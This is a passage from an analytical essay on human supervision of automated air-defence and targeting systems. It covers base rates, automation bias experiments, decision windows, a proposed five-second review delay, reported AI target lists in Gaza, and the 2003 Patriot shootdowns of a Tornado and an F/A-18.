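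Odds make it easier to add more evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it appears with a hostile aircraft than with a friendly one. For the label, this is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose the officer also has an infrared camera, which picks up a missile-like exhaust from half of hostile aircraft and from 1% of friendly ones. The likelihood ratio of such a detection is 50.

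| What the officer has | Odds, hostile to friendly | Chance that the aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Hostile" label | 99 to 1,000 | 9% |
| Label, repeated on a second screen | 99 to 1,000 | 9% |
| Label, and exhaust on the camera | 4,950 to 1,000 | 83% |

The camera helps this much only if it is independent of the classifier, meaning the two don't tend to make mistakes about the same aircraft. A second screen that draws on the same classification has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no information. It may even do harm, because an officer who takes it for confirmation could believe the chance is 83% when it is still 9%.

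A supervisor who sees the same data as the classifier can add something by noticing a feature that the classifier ignores. The officer at the invented battery did this when they saw that the track was slow for a missile. But a supervisor who interprets the data the same way as the software will agree with it whether it is right or wrong.

How far an officer can trust the label also depends on how common hostile aircraft are at the moment, which the label does not show. During a raid by 100 hostile aircraft, with 100 friendly ones in the air, the same label from the same classifier would be right 99% of the time. Even when the chance that the aircraft is hostile is only 9%, the officer should not ignore the label, because it has raised that chance about ninety-fold. If a missile could kill hundreds of people at the airbase, 9% is alarming and a good reason to look for independent evidence,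 if the officer has any.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper on factories and cockpits explains why automation makes it harder to find the skilled and attentive operators who might make up for a poor display. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave the operators with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These include the hardest ones, such as taking over when something has gone wrong.

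An operator who mostly monitors a machine is badly placed to take over from it. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be an expert. Operators also learn how the process behaves through practice, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this background. Even a skilled operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who must suddenly take over has had no such preparation.

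Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a human monitor cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. A company installs the computer because it can decide faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so the monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the monitor should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge concludes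 that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

This argument is convincing for a supervisor who has the same information as the computer and less ability to process it, but less so for one who has different information. The battery's officer cannot repeat the classifier's calculation, but a call from the hospital's flight desk would show that the result was wrong, even if the calculation was sound. The most important questions are therefore whether the supervisor has an independent source of information and whether people use such a source when they have one.

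Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that newer systems make Bainbridge's problems worse. Machine-learning software has no list of rules that a supervisor can read, and it may change as it learns, so the supervisor's understanding of it can become outdated without warning. Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is happening when it fails. A review of 37 studies found very little relation between how much people knew about a situation and how much they thought they knew. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, and 45% reported that it made them more complacent. An officer who feels well informed may therefore see no reason to phone for more information.

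### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the automation gave no prompt.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on both in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed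 to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on their screen.

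By Skitka's figures, students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But a student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' checking added almost nothing on balance, even though they had the independent evidence that the battery's officer lacks.

Professional pilots, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, made similar mistakes. In a simulator trial described by Aviation Today, researchers reminded pilots beforehand of five ways to check for an engine fire besides the fire warning. When a false warning appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also tested pilots of highly automated aircraft, found that some "remembered"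 seeing expected signs that had not been there, so pilots' own reports may not reliably show whether they checked.

Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Each individual or pair again faced six wrong instructions and six unannounced events.

| Remedy | Wrong instructions followed | Unannounced events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the two kinds of error | Fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6 | No significant effect |
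| Telling people that they must verify each instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Adding a second crew member | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Students ordered to verify followed an average of 3.3 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8, but the difference could easily be chance. The result for pairs is the most discouraging for military practice, because adding another person is a natural response to an accident. Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

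Later studies have used tasks closer to identifying aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. The pattern fits that explanation, but changing an answer is a rough measure of bias because some of the advice was right.

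In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

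The cadets' result is much better than that of Skitka's students, and it is the best evidence here that military supervisors need not follow a machine blindly. But the cadets' training may not explain it, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. West Point selects its cadets, these cadets volunteered for the study, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

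Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. Judging by the number of trials, however, the figure seems to include those in which a participant's first answer already agreed with the advice, leaving nothing to change. If so, it is weak evidence of distrust. Rejecting correct advice that often would be a serious problem for an air-defence crew, because it would mean ignoring real attacks.

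The experiment did not test errors of omission. An on-the-loop officer is especially at risk of making them, because the weapon fires unless the officer notices something the machine has missed. The cadets also had a picture of each aircraft, so the result shows how people treat advice when they have evidence of their own, but not how they would do with only a label.

### Explanations and confidence scores

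If a label gives the officer too little information, a designer might add the reasons for the label or a measure of confidence in it. Both are feedback about the automation, and they improve the officer's knowledge of what is in the sky only indirectly.

An explanation is most useful when it exposes an assumption the officer can check. If the display at the battery had read "hostile: low, outside corridor, no friendly reply", the officer might have realised that all three reasons also applied to a helicopter behind a ridge. An explanation such as "matches known threat pattern" would have sounded reassuring but given the officer nothing to check. Endsley warns that people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and look for evidence that fits it, so a plausible explanation could make a wrong label harder to reject.

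A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, also found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A confidence score will mislead the officer unless it accounts for how common hostile aircraft are where the battery is operating. If engineers tested the battery's classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly aircraft, it could display 99% confidence for a "hostile" label, and that figure would be accurate for the test. But in a sky with one hostile aircraft among 1,000 friendly ones, the same label would be right only 9% of the time.

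People do respond to statements about a system's quality. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description of the testing did not predict accuracy in this experiment. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. If a manufacturer's claims were exaggerated, the same habit would lead them to trust the system too much.

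### The case for better training and displays

Defenders of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from bad design. Automation transparency means showing people what the automation is doing and why. A summary published by the National Academies calls it one of the great successes of research in this field. The summary describes a 2022 review of 15 studies by Wickens, Helton and colleagues. Transparency reduced the harm when automation failed in 12 of the studies, sometimes eliminating it, and increased the harm in none. Transparency can come from a clear display during use or from training beforehand, such as teaching drivers that a car's sensors miss low-contrast objects in poor visibility.

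Cowen and Williams want the display to set out each step of a decision and make the operator question it and consider alternatives. They also argue that no amount of training can make up for a confusing display. Leveson wants supervisors to be able to experiment with the system and to keep doing some of the work by hand, because merely observing it erodes their skill and confidence. Bainbridge similarly suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants simulator training to teach general strategies for solving problems. Operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most training, because they get so little practice at work.

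These proposals would probably help, and the 15 studies are a good reason to reject the view that supervisors are bound to be ignorant. But transparency only shows people what the automation is doing with its data. With it, the battery's officer would have known that the classifier had received no friendly reply, but not that a wounded soldier was on board, because that depended on somebody sending the battery the new flight plan. Remedies can also backfire. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the field's own reliance on training, procedures and design, and use "irony" for a solution that makes a problem worse. The order to telephone headquarters before pressing hold would be an example, since it gave the officer better information but used up the time to act on it.

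The part of premise 2 about information therefore holds for a supervisor whose display only repeats the machine's conclusion, but is much weaker for one who has independent evidence and habitually checks it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions, so supplying the evidence is not enough. The experiments don't show how many working supervisors are of each kind.

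According to the National Academies' 2022 report, people supervising fast systems on the loop cannot be expected to step in before an error occurs, but they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from an outer control loop. Someone in that role needs to know how often "hostile" labels are false, in what weather, and on which side of the ridge. Headquarters could find this out by comparing a month of labels with flight records, provided the battery keeps the labels it did not act on.

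## What the supervisor has time to do

The officer at the invented battery correctly suspected that the target was friendly but pressed hold too late. Whether an officer can act in time depends on how fast the threat moves, how far away the radar detects it and how many other tracks need attention. Sometimes it also depends on how quickly a commander wants the work done.

### The delay rule

A controller can prevent only those violations that take longer to become irreversible than its total delay. This delay includes the time the sensor takes to report, the time the person takes to notice, understand and decide, and the time the equipment takes to respond. If the total delay is 12 seconds and the missile launches 10 seconds after the first sign of a mistake, the officer cannot stop the launch.

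Having enough time does not guarantee a good decision. The rule also allows for slow controllers such as headquarters, which can still correct problems that build up over weeks.

Designers can satisfy the rule by shortening the delay or by postponing the moment when the violation becomes irreversible. If the battery could destroy its own missile in flight, the officer would gain most of the missile's flight time. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second takes about ten seconds to reach a helicopter 10 km away and approaching at 70 metres per second.

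A quick first reaction matters less than acting well before the deadline. Louw et al. (2017) studied drivers taking over from automated cars and found that starting to avoid the obstacle too late predicted a collision, but a long takeover time did not.

### A decision window for the invented battery

Suppose a missile flies straight at the battery at a constant speed v. The radar detects it at range R, and the battery must intercept it no closer than range K. The missile takes (R − K)/v seconds to fly from R to K. The interceptor flies at speed u and needs K/u seconds to reach the same point, so it has to leave that much earlier. The system also spends s seconds forming and classifying a track before the officer has anything to judge. The decision window W is the time left over:

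W = (R − K)/v − K/u − s

The values R = 30 km, K = 3 km, u = 900 metres per second and s = 8 seconds are illustrative and describe no real system. With these values, a missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, needs 90 seconds to cover the 27 km. Subtracting 3.3 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 8 for the track leaves about 79 seconds. A missile at 900 metres per second needs only 30 seconds, which leaves about 19 after the same subtractions.

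| Situation | Threat at 300 m/s | Threat at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One threat | 79 s | 19 s |
| Ten threats at once, one officer | 8 s each | 2 s each |
| One threat, keeping time for a second shot | 68 s | 2 s |
| One threat, hidden by terrain until 10 km | 12 s | None |

The third row assumes that the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first shot hit. To leave time for a second shot, the first has to reach the faster missile about 10.5 km out, so the battery must fire much earlier. In the last row, the faster missile appears so late that even an instant decision could not stop it at 3 km.

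By the same formula, another 10 km of radar range would help more than a faster interceptor or faster track formation. It would add 33 seconds against the slower missile and 11 against the faster one. An infinitely fast interceptor would add only 3.3 seconds, and halving the time needed to form a track would add 4.

Dividing the window equally among ten threats is a simplification. An officer who could skip seven obvious missiles and examine three doubtful tracks would have about 26 seconds for each at the lower speed and 6 at the higher. But if the classifier selects the doubtful tracks, the officer will never look at a friendly aircraft that it has confidently mislabelled.

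W is the longest the battery can wait before it must fire. In automatic mode it may fire much sooner, and an officer with a veto has only until the countdown ends. The medical helicopter shows how much shorter the countdown can be than W. If the helicopter came into view at 10 km and flew at 70 metres per second, W would be about 89 seconds, which might well have been enough for the telephone call to headquarters.

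Designers could therefore tie the countdown to each track's speed and distance. Waiting would let a slow attack drone come closer, might leave the battery no time for a second shot, and could cause postponed decisions to pile up during a raid. For a lone, slow track outside a raid, waiting is probably still worthwhile.

### How quickly drivers regain awareness

Much of the evidence on how long a supervisor needs comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such handovers. They define takeover time as the time between the signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which the average across studies was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual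 studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Some drivers also take much longer than average, so a designer who plans for the average will leave some people without enough time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

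A driver can turn the wheel without understanding the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured this understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on an overhead view and marked whether each was moving slower than, faster than or at the same speed as their own.

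Participants' counts of the cars did not improve significantly with clips longer than 7 seconds, nor did their placing of the cars with clips longer than 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Lu and colleagues suggest that people first work out where the cars are and only then have attention to spare for how each is moving. Participants who felt short of time did not do reliably worse than the others, so a supervisor's sense of having had enough time may be a poor guide to whether they did.

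Even this experiment tested mainly perception, the first level of situation awareness. Participants didn't have to decide which cars mattered or respond to them. Other studies suggest that how much time drivers need depends on what they have to achieve. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven, and another study in which awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

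For this reason, Liang and colleagues recommend a time budget equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies where they could calculate the buffer, it averaged 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn against budgets that are much too long, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. If a battery announced every target several minutes ahead, its supervisor could likewise treat the warnings as false alarms.

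The alert itself can take up time. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) observed 30 people on public roads, who responded to a take-over request by looking away from the road, towards the instrument panel. An officer might similarly look at a flashing target announcement before looking at the evidence about the target.

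The exact numbers don't transfer to air defence. An officer should be faster than these drivers in some ways, because the officer is already on duty at the screen, has trained for the task and needs to press only one button. Radar also measures speed directly, so the officer does not have to estimate it by eye, the task that took Lu's participants longest.

Other differences make the officer's task harder. A driver can see that the object ahead is a lorry, but an officer has to infer what a track is from indirect signs, some of which may be missing. Most drivers have spent years driving by hand, while few officers have much experience of shooting down aircraft. The findings most likely to apply to officers are that people can act long before they understand the situation, and that some people take far longer than average. Against ten fast missiles, the battery's officer has 2 seconds for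 each, less than the average driver takes to begin steering.

### The five-second proposal

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress pass a law setting a minimum decision window of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

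The group would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. Examples in a shorter article, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, include C-RAM and the equipment that acts within milliseconds to protect vehicles from incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles. The rule would therefore not help an officer trying to stop the C-RAM gun from firing on a helicopter.

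The evidence for choosing five seconds is mixed. The group cites Lu and colleagues, and says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. But the study used no five-second clips, and although people stopped getting better at counting cars after seven seconds, they kept getting better at judging the cars' positions and speeds.

Earlier simulator studies that Lu and colleagues summarise offer better support. In one, few drivers with 2 seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, and those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Five seconds may therefore be enough to avoid an obvious obstacle but too short to find a hidden hazard, which is more like a friendly aircraft with a "hostile"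 label.

To show that waiting longer than about ten seconds does harm, the group relies on research into combat identification, the task of telling friend from enemy, citing *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2012) notes that blue force tracking, which shows soldiers where friendly units are, becomes less effective when its data lag behind events. That finding concerns soldiers looking at out-of-date positions, which is a different situation from an officer spending ten seconds examining a current one.

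The group also cites a US Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds. The UK government's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. If the inquiry is right, the accident is weak evidence about what people can do in ten seconds, but good evidence that waiting can help.

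The same accident shows a problem with the exemptions. According to the inquiry, the battery classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and engaged it in self-defence. If the law exempted any engagement of an apparent incoming munition, the delay would not apply to mistakes like this one. An exemption for named systems designed only to stop shells and rockets would be narrower and safer.

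The proposal also measures the delay separately for each recommendation, so an officer who receives several at once may have much less time for each one than the delay. If ten recommendations appear together, all ten delays can run out after five seconds, leaving an average of half a second of attention for each. A better rule would limit how many recommendations one person may receive in a given period.

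A waiting period also does not determine what happens when it ends. The group says its rule would make semi-autonomous operation, in which the machine waits for approval, the norm. But if the weapon fires after five seconds of silence, the person is still only on the loop. The law would have to prohibit the weapon from firing unless the person approves.

### Objections to a minimum delay

Some critics think a delay would give up a speed advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that its proposed minimum delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engaged at machine speed. It replies that US systems already work with communication delays, and that even fast ones such as Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. But the group puts those windows in the "low single-digit seconds", which could be shorter than its proposed minimum, and this partly weakens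 its reply.

The effect of a five-second delay depends heavily on the target. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 km in that time, and the delay uses more than a quarter of the invented battery's 19-second window. Against a target travelling at 300 metres per second, it uses about 6% of the available time. For a parked vehicle that will still be there in an hour, the delay makes almost no difference.

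Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, doubt that a last-second check adds much. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), they imagine an operator under fire, awake for 18 hours, who is asked to confirm a target with no time to review it independently. They write that the operator's click may "become a ritual". They would rather commanders set the area, duration and type of target beforehand, and keep final approval for the riskiest cases, such as attacks on people in cities.

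They also report a comparison by another retired general, John Murray. A young soldier who correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. Flash cards and laboratory tests don't show how either would do against decoys or in smoke. Still, the comparison suggests that giving a person time to overrule a machine can make the result worse, unless the person has information the machine lacks.

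An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who only rubber-stamps decisions adds delay without adding safety. It recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its task until real review is possible, or else admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the controls accordingly. Whether real review is possible is a sound test for any proposed minimum review time. Five seconds is enough when one clear question remains and the answer is on the screen, but not when the reviewer has to study intelligence reports.

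*Hands on the Trigger* describes time as necessary but not sufficient, and also calls for training, better displays and commanders who encourage people to question the machine. On that reading, the proposal would probably do some good, because it would rule out designs that give the supervisor no time and make anyone who wanted one argue for an exception. It would do much less to show that a supervisor who gets five seconds is in control.

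### Inherent and created scarcity

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish two reasons why people run out of time. Time may be inherently scarce, as when a missile is approaching, or an organisation may make it scarce by requiring staff to keep up with a machine. Both of their cases involve decision-support systems, which recommend actions that a person must authorise, so a human is formally in the loop throughout.

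Nuclear warning is their example of a case where time is inherently scarce. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time leaders have to establish whether the attack is real and decide how to respond. Supporters of AI in warning systems hope that software will recognise a launch sooner and so leave leaders more time.

Amoroso and colleagues call this hope an illusion, because someone must check the software. High accuracy in tests does not rule out a rare false alarm, and a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. The software may also make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. To use invented figures, if the software saves three minutes but takes four to check, leaders have one minute less than they would without it.

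The argument shows that faster detection may not help, but not that its net effect is negative. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate how much time it saves or how much time checking takes. People also have to check warnings from older systems, so only the extra checking should count against the software. The software might even shorten the work if it directed analysts to a second, independent sensor. Analysts do need to check its warnings, because real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms over its lifetime. Most of the invented classifier's "hostile" labels were wrong for the same reason.

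Even an inherent scarcity of time depends partly on policy. Nobody can make the missile slower, but a state that plans to launch on warning has to decide before impact, whereas a state whose forces could survive an attack and retaliate afterwards does not.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate created scarcity with reports about Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The magazines +972 and Local Call published the reports in 2023 and 2024, relying largely on anonymous sources within the Israeli military. The reports described several systems, including Habsora (or the Gospel) and Lavender, that generated lists of potential targets for people to approve or reject.

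One source said production had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Staff compared the work to a factory, felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced, and said they had no time to examine a target in depth. A source quoted in the report on Lavender said reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The report said Lavender was known to make errors in about 10% of cases.

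The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described its information systems as tools for analysts. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did but are partly compatible on the review. A directive can require an independent examination while the people applying it feel pressed to finish in 20 seconds. Records of how long reviewers spent on each case, and how often they rejected one, would do much to settle the matter. Without them, the reports are serious allegations by people who say they took part, and they do not measure how the whole military worked.

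If the reports are accurate, the check could catch very little. Confirming that a target is male would show whether the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not whether it had marked the wrong man. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that this practice breaches the legal duty to take precautions in attack. Their conclusion is reasonable on the facts they assume, but the military disputes those facts.

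High output alone does not seem to force reviews to be so short. Ten analysts working eight hours each could spend 48 minutes on each of 100 targets a day. The staffing figure is hypothetical, and some targets move before a long review can finish. But when the target is a building, or a person the military expects to find again, the deadline comes mostly from the commander.

Incentives can make the pressure worse. Amoroso and colleagues note that reviewers may take the blame if they override the software and the override goes wrong, but can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation. More review time may change little if rejecting a target still counts against the reviewer.

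### What slowing down can remedy

Created scarcity is the kind that slowing down can remedy. A commander can lower the quota, add reviewers, or stop the software from issuing new recommendations until people have dealt with the old ones. These measures reduce output somewhat, and they have to be large enough to matter. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would not have changed the practice in Gaza, where reviewers reportedly had 20 seconds.

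Any compulsory delay reduces the time available to respond to an incoming missile, so it is sensible to exempt true munition interceptors from the delay. A longer-range radar can provide more time. Keeping friendly aircraft away from the battery reduces the number of doubtful tracks, and assigning more officers gives each of them fewer to judge, provided they don't duplicate one another's work.

The claim about time in premise 2 is therefore true of one officer facing a fast raid, and often of anyone with only a short countdown, but it is not true of all supervision of automated weapons. The officer in the invented battery could have had well over a minute for the helicopter, and people reviewing a list of buildings could have hours. Anyone who says that a supervisor lacked time should also say who or what set the deadline.

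When physics sets the time available for a decision, people can still do some of the thinking earlier. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders authorise a fast system's actions in advance, much as patients record which treatments they would want if they later became unable to decide. Before deployment, people would run the system in a simulation slow enough for them to work through each of its decisions, so they could spend an hour on a choice that the system will later have to make in two seconds.

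## Accidents under human supervision

Accident inquiries show whether real supervisors lacked information or time, as premise 2 supposes. For each accident, the useful questions are which safety constraint was violated, who was meant to enforce it, what that person knew, how long they had, whether they had authority to act, and which higher layer had already failed. Some of the best-documented cases involve Patriot, a US Army missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

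### How Patriot came to run in automatic mode

Patriot can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

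In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to take part in every step. Patriot's apparent success made the Army confident in automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but could not persuade the developers of the system and its training.

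In 2003 Patriot's automation did what the Army mainly wanted from it, which was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

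### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The people who programmed the criteria had in effect made part of the Patriot crew's decision long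 before the war.

Both the aircraft and the battery had identification problems. The board concluded that a fault had stopped the Tornado from answering Patriot's encrypted query, called Mode 4. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen didn't know that their aircraft wasn't identifying itself as friendly. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. If the Tornado's equipment had lost power, it might not have answered a Mode 1 query either, but the board still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

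The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link showing the wider airspace. The board thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, but without this equipment they had few ways to find out more in that time. They could still have given the computer time to reclassify the track, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

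Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, but gives this figure in a remark about ballistic missiles and does not explain when the interval starts. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its estimate deserves more weight.

Those who planned the airspace could also have prevented the shootdown. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but whoever wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A procedure existed for aircraft whose friend-or-foe equipment had failed, but it could not help a crew that did not know of the failure. US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own investigation and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. American Forces Press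 Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

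On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile, heading towards the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre ordered a launch, and the interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

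Hawley gives a different account of both the track and the order. In his version, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for the missile, and found the F/A-18. Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, also describes an order to bring the battery "to launch status". This fits Hawley's version, though the summary presents the launch as intended.

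If Hawley is right, this was lethal mode confusion. "Ready" was a harmless command in semi-automatic mode but an order to fire in automatic mode. The standby rule was supposed to give people a second look, but it changed when they had to take it. Once the director gave the order, the only remaining safeguard was to abort the missile in flight.

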